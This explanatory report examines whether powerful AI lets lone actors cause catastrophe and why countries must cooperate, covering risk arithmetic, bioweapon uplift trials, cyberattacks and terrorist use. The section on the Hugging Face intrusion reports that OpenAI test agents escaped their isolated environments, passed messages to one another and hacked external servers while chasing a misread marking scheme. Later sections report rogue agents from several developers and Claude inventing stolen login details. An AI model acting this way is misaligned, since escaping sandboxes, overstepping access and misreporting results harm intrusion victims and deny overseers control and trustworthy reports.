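# International collaboration to prevent a single bad actor from misusing powerful AI

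## What does it mean for one person or group to misuse powerful AI?

Proposals for governments to work together against the misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) rest on two claims. The first is that advanced AI could let one person or a small group cause harm on a scale that once took a state. The second is that no country can prevent this alone, because an attacker may live in one country, use an AI model from another and strike a third. The proposals are concerned with malicious actors, meaning individuals or small groups who set out to cause serious harm. Most of these are also non-state actors, meaning they do not act for any government. One example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult whose 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people.

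*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) argues that when many people have access to a dangerous technology, one of them is enough to cause devastation, however responsibly the rest behave. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, an essay from an unofficial US-Chinese dialogue on AI and national security, Chan describes "safety arbitrage", in which malicious actors look for the least restrictive AI system available. Strict rules in one country may therefore only send them to another.

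If AI adds little to what an attacker can already do, governments have little to cooperate on. If AI adds a lot, but a country can protect itself with its own vaccines, policing and network defences, cooperation is useful but not necessary.

### Frontier models and who controls them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, answer questions about biology and draft a letter. Because the definition is relative, a model that was at the frontier two years ago may be ordinary now, even though it has lost none of its abilities. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that drew on more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system at hundreds of millions of dollars. Using one costs far less. According to Chan,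 access to the best models costs several hundred dollars.

In 2025, leading AI systems reached gold-medal standard on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, with little or no human oversight. By August 2026, there were stronger claims. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a statement from OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, describes models that can find and exploit weaknesses across several computer systems unless sufficient safeguards stop them. It predicts that other developers' models, including freely downloadable ones, will soon match them.

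A model's usefulness to an attacker depends on its uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with the other tools they have, such as a search engine. High test scores do not establish uplift, and Bengio and colleagues warn that test results are an unreliable guide to real-world results. To estimate uplift, researchers can give one group of people a model and another group only the internet, set both the same task and compare how they do. A model that recites accurate facts about a disease gives no uplift to someone who could have found and used the same facts in a textbook, but one that works out why a beginner's experiment keeps failing may give a lot. Chan distinguishes between AI that adds speed and scale to what a group already does and AI that gives the group a new ability. The claim that one person could do what once took a state depends heavily on AI giving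 people new abilities, and how much uplift current models give is disputed.

How much anyone can control the use of a model depends on where it runs. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and users send it requests through a website, an app or their own software. The provider can watch for dangerous requests, refuse them, close an account or change the model for everyone at once. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers set during training that determine the model's output. They can then run the model on their own machines and alter it. Meta's Llama models and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, are open-weight models.

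Which safeguards work depends on whether people use a model through its developer or download its weights. To stop a model from helping with harm, developers train it to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, check who their users are and monitor how they behave. Users still sometimes get harmful output from models with these protections, so developers apply several at once. Much of this protection is lost with an open-weight model, because the developer has no account to close and no requests to monitor, and a motivated user can modify the model so that it no longer refuses. The developer also can't recall the model. Websites that distribute it can delete their copies, which deters casual users but doesn't remove copies that people have already saved.

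Any restriction on open weights would give up some of their benefits. Researchers can examine the models for flaws, hospitals can keep patients' data on their own computers, and people in poorer countries can adapt systems they could never afford to build. The best open-weight models also trail the best hosted ones, by less than a year according to an estimate from Bengio and colleagues. Hosted models can lose their protection too, because a thief who copied the weights could run a frontier model with nobody monitoring its use. As of December 2025, no such theft had been publicly confirmed.

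### Misuse, loss of control and state use

Misuse occurs when a person deliberately uses AI to cause harm. In public discussion, people often confuse it with AI agents acting against their developers' wishes or with governments using AI as a weapon.

An intrusion in July 2026 shows where the first of these boundaries lies. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement and did not know who was responsible. The company reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that the agent was its own.

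OpenAI had been testing how well its models could attack software. The models had weaker safeguards than the public versions and ran in computing environments that were supposed to have no open route to the internet. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents working on the unsolved tasks found ways to leave messages for one another, reached the internet and searched for answers on other companies' systems. They broke into Hugging Face, ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Most of the agents already had the correct answers. OpenAI found that they carried on because they had wrongly inferred that the marking scheme required something more.

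In OpenAI's words, the agents took "dangerous actions that no human directed". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, accepted that account, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes him as believing there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, similarly said in Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

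The intrusion was therefore not misuse. Under the scheme used by Bengio and colleagues, it was a malfunction. It fell short of loss of control, which they define as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. OpenAI's monitoring picked up the activity on 19 July, and the company began to stop the tests.

The label matters because the remedies differ. Identity checks on customers would not have helped here, since no customer was involved, but tighter isolation and faster monitoring might have. The case is still relevant to misuse, because a person who deliberately directed the same agents at the same target would have had the same abilities available. The victim also took days to learn whether the attack came from a criminal, a foreign government or somebody's experiment. A government under a larger attack could face the same uncertainty with far more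 at stake. The incident helped to move governments, including those of the United States and China, to talk.

Some dangers belong both to misuse and to other categories of AI risk. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. One category covers people who use AI as a weapon. Another covers dangerous capabilities themselves, which could cause harm through misuse, malfunction or accident. The researchers acknowledge that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both.

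In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, the experts who rated weapons and cyberattacks gave, on average, a 21% chance that AI-enabled harm of this kind would be catastrophic between 2025 and 2030, and 12% if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions. "Catastrophic" could mean a million deaths or losses of $100 billion, and a cyberattack might cause the losses without killing anyone. Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as summaries of expert belief. They are not the probability that one person or small group will cause a catastrophe, because the category also includes harm caused by armies and intelligence services.

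A government that uses AI as a weapon also intends harm, but it differs from a malicious actor, as the term is used here, in what can restrain it. A government can build its own models, so a company's safeguards may not constrain it, but it has territory, trade and armed forces that other governments can threaten or bargain over. A small group usually has none of these, and it depends on models, materials and services that others supply. Zheng Lefeng, replying to Chan in the same collection, sees this as an opportunity for the United States and China to cooperate, since they could keep the most dangerous capabilities away from third parties without asking each other to slow down.

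Cooperation is harder when states work through proxies, which are armed groups or hackers who serve a government's purposes while the government keeps its distance. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) describes how such groups gain military skills. Some of their members travel to war zones to learn, and some governments train and equip them directly, as Iran did over four decades to build its network of allied forces. So far, these routes have carried conventional skills and equipment. Kempkey and colleagues expect AI capabilities to follow, but acknowledge that this is an inference. State-linked groups and ordinary criminals both already use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks. A government that arms a proxy has reason to hide it, which makes that government an awkward partner in any scheme to keep dangerous tools from such groups.

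Qi Haotian, another of Chan's respondents, says the division is also blurred because models, data and skilled people constantly cross borders, and most of them belong to companies, universities or individual developers. A treaty between governments would not bind these organizations and developers unless each government also acted at home.

### The harms that the argument concerns

The argument is about biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks on critical systems, and terrorism planned or carried out with the help of AI.

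AI could reduce the expertise an attacker needs to develop biological weapons. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. Experts at an April 2026 meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety warned that AI's improving abilities in tasks such as pathogen design were already lowering the expertise required (*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, 2026). The companies' decisions were precautions and the warning was a judgement, so neither measures how much AI helps an attacker. An attacker also needs materials and equipment, and Bengio and colleagues found it hard to say how much of an obstacle these remain.

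The relevant cyberattacks are those that could shut down something a country depends on. Chan's example is an attack on a major utility or bank that defenders struggle to stop and that destabilises the energy or financial system. Terrorism overlaps with both weapons and cyberattacks, but also includes cruder violence. Attackers used AI while planning several incidents in 2025, including the bombing of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas. Kempkey and colleagues report limited evidence that AI made these attacks more effective than older methods would have.

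Fraud and propaganda are far more common than any of these. Chan includes phishing and misinformation among his threats. Criminals use deepfakes (AI-generated audio or video of real people) to cheat victims every day. Qi points out that deepfakes do limited damage in isolation but can destabilise a fragile society as part of a coordinated campaign.

Using AI for fraud differs from using it to start a pandemic in how the harm adds up. A country loses money to fraud through a very large number of separate thefts, so a measure that stops half of the fraudsters prevents roughly half of the loss, and banks and police can learn from the thefts that succeed. A measure that stops half of the people trying to start a pandemic would be worth having, but it would be much less reassuring, because one attacker who got through could cause all of the harm.

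## Why might one malicious actor be enough?

The idea that technology could give one person the destructive power of a state is older than today's AI models. Joy (2000), then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in *Why the future doesn't need us* that genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) would put mass destruction within reach of individuals. A nuclear bomb had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes had usually required large operations. Joy expected the new technologies to need neither rare materials nor large facilities, so knowledge alone would be enough to use them. Unlike a bomb, some could also copy themselves and spread, as an engineered organism can.

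The astronomer Rees focused more on who might attack. In *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, an article about his 2003 book *Our Final Century?*, he wrote that there will still be embittered loners in the middle of the century, however much else changes, and that in a world exposed to biological and cyber threats a single one could be "one too many". In 2017 he bet the psychologist Steven Pinker $400 that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. After Covid-19, the science writer Matt Ridley argued in The Spectator that Rees had won, but according to UnHerd the bet was still unsettled when its term ended. Even a win would be weak evidence about malicious actors, because the bet also covers laboratory accidents and the origin of Covid-19 remains disputed.

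In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes the lack of a black ball so far to luck, and a technology can't be uninvented once it is drawn.

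Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". Making a nuclear bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are very difficult to produce. He imagines a world in which a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass would be enough. Secrecy would fail because other physicists would make the same discovery, and no government could remove all the glass and batteries. A small fraction of people would use such a weapon regardless of the consequences to themselves, and they would destroy many cities. Bostrom calls these people the "apocalyptic residual".

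One attacker is enough only if a single attack does enough damage, which is why the discussion focuses mainly on biological weapons. Even if nuclear bombs were easy to make, it would take hundreds of attackers to ruin a civilisation, although they would not need to coordinate. Bostrom also considers a harder case, in which five semi-skilled people need a year to build one small nuclear device. Most cities would probably survive that. But if the same team could spend the year making a biological agent that killed billions after one release, he thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years.

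The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world acquires far stronger preventive policing and global governance. "Devastation" means killing at least 15% of the world's population or cutting world economic output by more than half for over a decade. Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

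Hendrycks and colleagues apply similar reasoning to AI. They cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to technology needed to create new pathogens, and they expect AI assistants to multiply that number many times. They also worry about recklessness. If one research team releases a biological AI system because it believes the benefits outweigh the risks, it decides for everyone, including the teams that judged the release too dangerous.

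The argument needs five premises:

- Some people want to cause mass death, and punishment will not deter all of them.
- Technology is giving more people the means to do it.
- One successful attack could be catastrophic.
- Governments cannot reliably stop every attacker in advance.
- Defences will not improve fast enough to make up for the growing number of capable people.

### The arithmetic

Suppose that *N* people have the means to carry out a catastrophic attack, and that each has the same independent chance *p* of doing so in a given year. Each person's chance of not doing so is 1 − *p*. The chance that nobody does is 1 − *p* multiplied by itself *N* times, so the chance of at least one attack is:

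1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If *N* is 100,000 and *p* is one in a million, the chance is about 9.5% a year and 63% over ten years. If *N* is a million and *p* stays the same, the chance is 63% in a single year. These numbers illustrate the formula and are not estimates, and nobody has measured *p*.

Hendrycks and colleagues write that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to the number of people able to cause one. This is a good approximation while the risk is small. If each of the 30,000 people in their estimate had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a pandemic in a given year, the yearly chance of at least one would be about 3%. With a hundred times as many people, it would be 95%. Adding still more people would mostly increase the number of attacks, not the chance of at least one.

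The value of *p* is the chance that a capable person wants mass death, multiplied by the chance that someone who wants it makes an attempt in a given year and the chance that an attempt succeeds. If these chances were one in 10,000, one in ten and one in ten, *p* would be one in a million. Among 100,000 capable people, ten would then want mass death, and on average they would make one attempt a year and cause one catastrophe a decade.

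| Quantity | What it measures | Policies that act on it |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | How many people have the means | Limits on access to dangerous models; protection of model weights against theft |
| Motive | How many of them want mass death | Deradicalisation; mental-health care |
| Attempt | How many of those try in a given year | The threat of arrest and punishment |
| Success | How many attempts become catastrophes | Police work that interrupts plots; checks on buyers of dangerous materials; vaccines and other defences |

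The course organiser AI Safety Fundamentals describes nonproliferation as a way to reduce the number of actors who can make a harmful decision on their own. It lists deterrence separately because deterrence changes people's incentives, not their abilities. Deterrence is of limited use against the people in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, who are by definition willing to suffer severe consequences.

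Halving any of the four quantities roughly halves the risk only while the risk is low. With 100,000 capable people and a *p* of one in a million, halving one of them cuts the yearly risk from 9.5% to 4.9%. With ten million capable people, the same change would leave the risk above 99%. Modest policies therefore achieve the most before the means have spread widely.

### Why the means spread

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* why an AI capability that only a few companies have at first tends to reach many more people. Training a model to a given standard gets cheaper because chips do more computation per dollar and better algorithms need less computation for the same result. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a dollar bought in AI chips doubled about every two years. Between 2012 and 2022, better algorithms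 halved the computation needed for a fixed result every nine months, as measured by reaching 93% accuracy on a standard image-recognition test. Together, these trends imply that the cost of a fixed result falls about 160-fold in four years. The recorded cost of training a model to that accuracy fell by a similar factor, from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

As efficiency improves, any given amount of spending on computation buys better performance. A fixed level of performance therefore costs less each year, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Someone who spends a fixed amount also gets better performance each year, which they call the performance effect.

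If a dangerous capability appears once a model passes a certain level of performance, the companies that spend the most reach it first. Smaller companies reach it after further gains in efficiency, and eventually an individual can afford it. By then the biggest spenders have moved well ahead. Governments therefore get some warning, because they can look for dangerous capabilities in a handful of companies' models before those capabilities spread.

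There may be little warning before *N* rises because, as Pilz and colleagues acknowledge, people can use models they could never have trained. Anyone who obtains published or stolen weights gets the model's capabilities at once. Since the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the frontier, *N* could rise much faster than we would expect from the falling cost of training. Some dangerous tools may also need little computation from the start. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about a thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-3, a language model from the same period.

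But cheaper AI does not automatically make destruction cheaper, because an attacker needs more than a model, and the price of the other things may not fall. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a reply to Bostrom, the economist Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making it steadily easier for small groups to destroy on a large scale. The access effect is good evidence that AI capabilities spread, but on its own it does not answer Hanson's doubt, because it does not show how much those capabilities add to an attack.

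### Are there enough people who want mass death?

Bostrom argues that in a large enough population somebody will do almost anything, whether from ideological hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity. Most violent groups have political aims and need supporters, whom indiscriminate killing on a vast scale would repel. But he finds it plausible that more than one person in a million (about 8,000 people worldwide) would destroy a city if it were easy and could not be deterred. He offers no count to support the figure. His nearest evidence comes from criminal hackers, who have cut off cities' services for ransom. He concedes that far fewer people would be willing to use a nuclear weapon, but notes that Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons.

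Governments could try to shrink the "apocalyptic residual", the group of people willing to cause mass destruction. The astronomer Ćirković, in a reply to Bostrom, recommends deradicalisation. Bostrom expects little from changing people's motives and estimates that halving the group would cut this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether a future weapon would require one willing attacker or thousands. Halving the group helps only if the number required falls between its new size and its old one. If one attacker is enough, plenty remain, and if the weapon requires far more attackers than exist, halving makes no difference. His estimate covers the whole range of imaginable technologies. For a particular weapon that few people can make, however, removing half of the would-be attackers removes almost half of the risk.

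People with the motive to kill many others may also rarely have the skill. Becoming a biologist takes years, usually spent among colleagues who might notice that something is wrong, and people consumed by hatred or delusion may not finish the training. Joy wrote that the world was lucky that Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist. Kaczynski killed three people in 17 years. If people like him seldom acquire dangerous skills, multiplying the average rate of murderous intent by the number of skilled people overstates the risk.

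Someone posted letters containing anthrax in the United States in 2001, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender worked at a US Army biodefence laboratory. The suspect died before prosecutors could charge him, and some scientists dispute the finding. If the FBI was right, years of training and supervision did not prevent one of the laboratory's own staff from carrying out the attack.

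The best reply to this objection is that AI could give skill to people who already have the motive. An attacker who gets expertise from a model does not have to spend years in a laboratory where other people can observe them. These new attackers might have more dangerous intentions than today's experts, even if they were worse at carrying them out.

For the same reason, the past is only a partial guide. Suppose that 30,000 people had been able to cause a catastrophe for 20 years. If *p* had been one in 100,000, the chance of no attack in that time would have been about 0.25%, so a *p* that high looks implausible. If *p* had been one in a million, the chance would have been 55%. Twenty years without an attack is therefore too short a record to tell a *p* of one in a million from zero. That record also covers only trained people, not the newcomers whom AI might help.

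### What Aum Shinrikyo lacked

Unlike most would-be mass killers, Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and a leader whose followers would kill for him, and it wanted to bring about the end of the world. In the Tokyo subway attack, five of its members released the nerve agent sarin, killing 13 people and injuring about 5,800, according to Hendrycks and colleagues. The cult had intended to kill far more people, and its attempts to use biological weapons caused no known deaths.

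If an organisation with these advantages did so badly, a lone amateur with a chatbot seems unlikely to do better. However, a patient expert adviser might have corrected the cult's mistakes, and AI could become such an adviser. How much it would help depends on which mistakes mattered. AI could help a group that misunderstood the science, but it would do less for one that was short of time, badly managed or forced to work in secret. Aum, for example, rushed the subway attack because it expected a police raid, and expert advice would not have removed that time pressure.

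The case is less reassuring about whether governments can stop attackers in advance. Members of the cult had killed people with sarin in the city of Matsumoto nine months before the subway attack, but the police did not stop the group in time. The death toll in Tokyo was low more because of the attackers' failings than because of the state's vigilance.

Some of those failings involved hands-on skill. Laboratory work relies on tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and find hard to put into words. Correct instructions may be of little use to someone who has never done the work, and Joy's prediction that knowledge alone would be enough has not come true for biological weapons. An AI model that can diagnose why a procedure failed could provide some of what a beginner would otherwise learn from a supervisor, and researchers have begun running controlled trials to measure how much. An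 attacker might also recruit someone with the missing skill, although each recruit is another person who could inform the police. Other technologies are also lowering the barrier. Hendrycks and colleagues report that the cost of synthesising genes has been halving about every 15 months.

Cyberattacks are the easiest attacks to automate because they require no laboratory work. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, did not need anyone to do physical work. However, a single successful cyberattack is less likely to be catastrophic, because victims can often restore their systems from backups, and malware does not kill people unless it disrupts something their lives depend on.

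### Are attempts independent?

Bostrom expects that one spectacular attack would give other people the idea. It would also lead governments to lock up materials and watch suspects more closely. Imitators could carry out several more attacks before defenders have adapted, though imitation does not make the first attack any more likely.

Attackers also face the same obstacles. If a type of weapon turns out to be much harder to make than experts feared, everyone who tries will fail. Suppose *p* is equally likely to be zero or two in a million. The average is still one in a million, but with 100,000 capable people the chance of an attack within ten years is 43%, not 63%. Using a single best guess for *p* in the formula therefore tends to overstate the chance of at least one attack. A government would still want to prepare for the worse possibility, in which the ten-year chance is 86%.

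### Do defenders gain as much as attackers?

Because of the performance effect, the biggest spenders keep getting better models, and Pilz and colleagues suggest that they could use these to build defensive tools that stay ahead of what attackers have. In cybersecurity, for example, a leading company's model could find software flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker models. If models stopped improving, defenders would lose their advantage in quality, but a large company could still run more copies than an attacker could afford. This defense works only if the owners of vulnerable systems, such as hospitals with old software, install the repairs.

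An attacker using a biological weapon may have the advantage even when the defender has the better model. Pilz and colleagues warn that an excellent protein-prediction model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone developed with a weaker one. Defenders may also have little time. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the omicron variant of Covid-19 infected a quarter of the United States and half of Europe within 100 days of its detection. To stop a pathogen that spread as fast, defenders would have to develop, test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine in under 100 days.

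Some defences work against diseases that nobody has identified yet. Bostrom mentions better air filters and outbreak monitoring, which governments can put in place beforehand. If these defences spread faster than the means of attack, the chance that an attempt becomes a catastrophe could fall while *N* rises, and the overall risk need not grow. According to AI Safety Fundamentals, the danger is greatest after a harmful capability becomes available and before affordable protection exists. People can download a model's weights in hours, but installing air filters across a country's schools, offices and trains takes years.

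## How much does AI help malicious actors today?

The clearest evidence that AI helps malicious actors comes from hacking and conventional violence such as bombings. The evidence is weaker for biological weapons, which could do the most damage in a single attack. Most tests measure what a model knows or whether it will answer a dangerous question, and very few measure uplift, which is how much more a malicious actor can do with the model than without it.

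### Biological and chemical weapons

AI models do better than most virologists on a written test of working out why an experiment has failed. The nonprofit SecureBio and several universities wrote the test's 322 questions, choosing problems that are hard to solve with a web search. Virologists averaged 22.1% in their own specialties and OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%, according to TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears*. The latest models score 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The same article describes a February 2026 study in which biology novices took the test with AI help and scored 28%. That is above the experts' average but far below the models' own scores, so the novices presumably failed to get many of the right answers from the AI, or to recognise them.

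Laboratory work is harder to test. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners do it. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five tasks without human guidance. Three of the tasks were the core steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. The AI group could use any model from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic (the company behind Claude), including OpenAI's o3. None of the models had the usual safety filters.

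Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The trial therefore provided no evidence that AI helped beginners complete the tasks.

This trial is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with AI. They calculate that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

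Results on the individual tasks suggest a small benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% kept a cell culture growing, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval, 0.74 to 2.62, includes no effect but makes a fivefold increase very unlikely. The pooled estimate deserves less weight than the main comparison because the researchers had not planned it before the trial.

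If the beginners failed because laboratory skill has to be learned by hand, better models might not change much. Both groups rated YouTube, where they could watch someone do the work, as more helpful than any single AI model. But more than half of the internet group succeeded with the cell culture, a task the researchers had expected to depend heavily on hands-on skill. SecureBio and the think tank RAND analysed the participants' conversations with the models and found frequent bad advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. The AI group ordered its first materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to order the right ones. Bad advice is a more worrying explanation for the failures than a lack of hands-on skill, because developers are steadily reducing the models' errors.

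A real attacker would face some difficulties that the participants did not. The researchers gave the participants a stocked laboratory and let them attempt the tasks separately, and the participants did not have to hide their work from the police. But an attacker might also have advantages. The participants had four hours of training in how to use AI and were not allowed to study the tasks outside their sessions, while a determined attacker could spend years on both. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

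In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera argues that the number of steps involved protects us. If a plan has seven steps and each has a 50% chance of working, the whole plan has a 0.8% chance. Making one step 1.4 times as likely to succeed raises that only to 1.1%, but if AI improved all seven steps by that much, it would rise to about 8%. Olvera expects AI to help substantially only with the early stages. The trial suggests that the help may be spread across more stages, although the help was small and the trial didn't cover obtaining materials or releasing a weapon.

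#### Newer models

The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported that major models could reliably write laboratory protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments. The models in the trial had often failed at such detailed planning. However, even a sound protocol is only useful to someone who can carry it out.

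For the newest models, the public must rely largely on the developers' own assessments. OpenAI rates a model's biological and chemical capability as "High" if the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. The next level, "Critical", includes helping an expert create a new and highly dangerous threat. In 2025, OpenAI added safeguards as a precaution for models that might have reached High.

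Anthropic also has separate thresholds for known and novel weapons. In its June 2026 system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons. The claim about uplift is stronger than anything the laboratory trial supports, but it concerns attackers with money and staff, and it is a company's judgement of its own product.

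No large biological or chemical attack has tested any of these estimates. The computer scientist Stephen Casper told the Harvard Gazette in October 2026 that there had been no major incidents so far (*Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, 2026). He mentioned an attack in India in which, he said, the people involved had consulted AI models about toxic substances such as ricin. He takes this as a sign that models have some capability, though nobody knows how much they could help an attacker.

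The historical record is mildly reassuring. Homeland Security Newswire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future* reports that terrorists produced only crude weapons of this kind in the two decades after the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The article nevertheless predicts that AI will change this, partly because the people now raising the alarm are AI executives, not politicians. Those executives know their models well, but their warnings are forecasts. Jasper Götting of SecureBio offers a more concrete reason for concern in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. He sees a stark difference between getting all the information put together in response to one question and having to search for the pieces yourself, probably without success. In the trial, this convenience made the beginners faster but not noticeably more accurate. Models that make fewer mistakes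 could improve both speed and accuracy.

### Cyberattacks

AI agents can already carry out long cyberattacks with little human help, at least against weak defences. AISI built a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, from first entry to full control. No model finished all 32 until April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts. By May, the best result was 6 of 10. The simulation had no security staff trying to stop the attack, so these results do not mean a model could take over a well-defended bank.

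In 2026, agents built by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google went rogue and broke into hundreds of business and government systems in Australia and the United States, according to the Harvard Gazette. Like the intrusion at Hugging Face, these cases show that AI agents can break into real networks, although they weren't cases of misuse.

In November 2025, Anthropic published the best-known account of deliberate misuse. It said attackers had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while humans chose the targets and approved the important steps. Claude also made things up, for example by claiming to have obtained login details that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

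Anthropic blamed the attack on a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The case is weak evidence about what one person could do, because a state can supply skilled operators, time and a list of targets. But the group relied mostly on widely available hacking tools and a commercial AI model, so an attacker with less money could get much of the same equipment. A lone attacker might lack the skill to put it together and to notice when the AI was wrong.

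A case that Anthropic reported in August 2025 is closer to the lone attacker. A cybercriminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and to demand ransoms for it. Work that would normally have needed a team took far fewer people. The crime was serious, but it was extortion and did not bring down a power grid or a financial system.

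Casper believes the latest hosted models may already be good enough to direct large numbers of agents against important infrastructure or companies. He estimates that open-weight models trail them by about six months. In October 2026 he said that an open-weight model might match the hacking abilities of Mythos 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas. He expects the resulting disruption to be temporary.

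### Terrorism

The most detailed evidence of a terrorist group using AI comes from Nigeria. In *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) describes her interviews with former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist insurgency in the country's north-east. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 people. ADF Magazine reports that the interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists who were last involved in 2024.

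Former members told Juelich that both main factions had been using AI since 2023 to plan attacks, maintain weapons, improve explosives, hide from the authorities and review failed operations. The factions had specialised units and internal training for this. "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," one former commander said, according to an extract from Juelich's article on Homeland Security Newswire.

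The Indian Express' *How terrorist groups are using AI to gain an edge in battle* describes how a trench stopped a group's fighters from reaching a military base on motorcycles. The group asked a chatbot how to jump the trench, and mechanics modified the motorcycles on the chatbot's advice. The riders then practised over pits filled with broken glass and fire, and some died. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that eight made the jump. The chatbot's advice was useful, but the group also needed mechanics, motorcycles and riders willing to risk death in training.

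The interviews show that the group used AI and believed it was useful, but not how much difference it made. Juelich's study explicitly leaves open whether AI made Boko Haram more effective, as the Bulgarian news site Actualno notes in *ИИ учи терористи как да бъдат по-добри*. Former members could misremember events or exaggerate, and nobody can observe how the same attacks would have gone without AI. Because the interviewees had left the group by 2024 or soon after, they describe models much weaker than today's.

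Boko Haram is a large armed group, so we can learn only a little from its experience about one person working alone. Its experience is more relevant to cooperation between countries, because members opened accounts outside Nigeria and the Islamic State sent people to train them. Daniel Byman, a terrorism researcher at Georgetown University, told reporters that terrorist groups were "mixing and matching" AI systems to avoid safeguards, which is similar to the safety arbitrage that Chan describes.

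Other armed groups have also used AI. Juelich writes that the Houthis, who control much of Yemen, used Claude Code in place of a human software engineer to write guidance software for a rocket. That is more technically ambitious than asking for tactical advice, but a movement with its own rockets already has many things that a lone attacker lacks.

#### Individual attackers

There is more evidence about individuals, but it is harder to interpret. The German broadcaster DW lists attacks and foiled plots in the United States, Canada, Israel, Finland, France and Austria that involved AI, but adds that security agencies often do not say exactly how the suspects used it.

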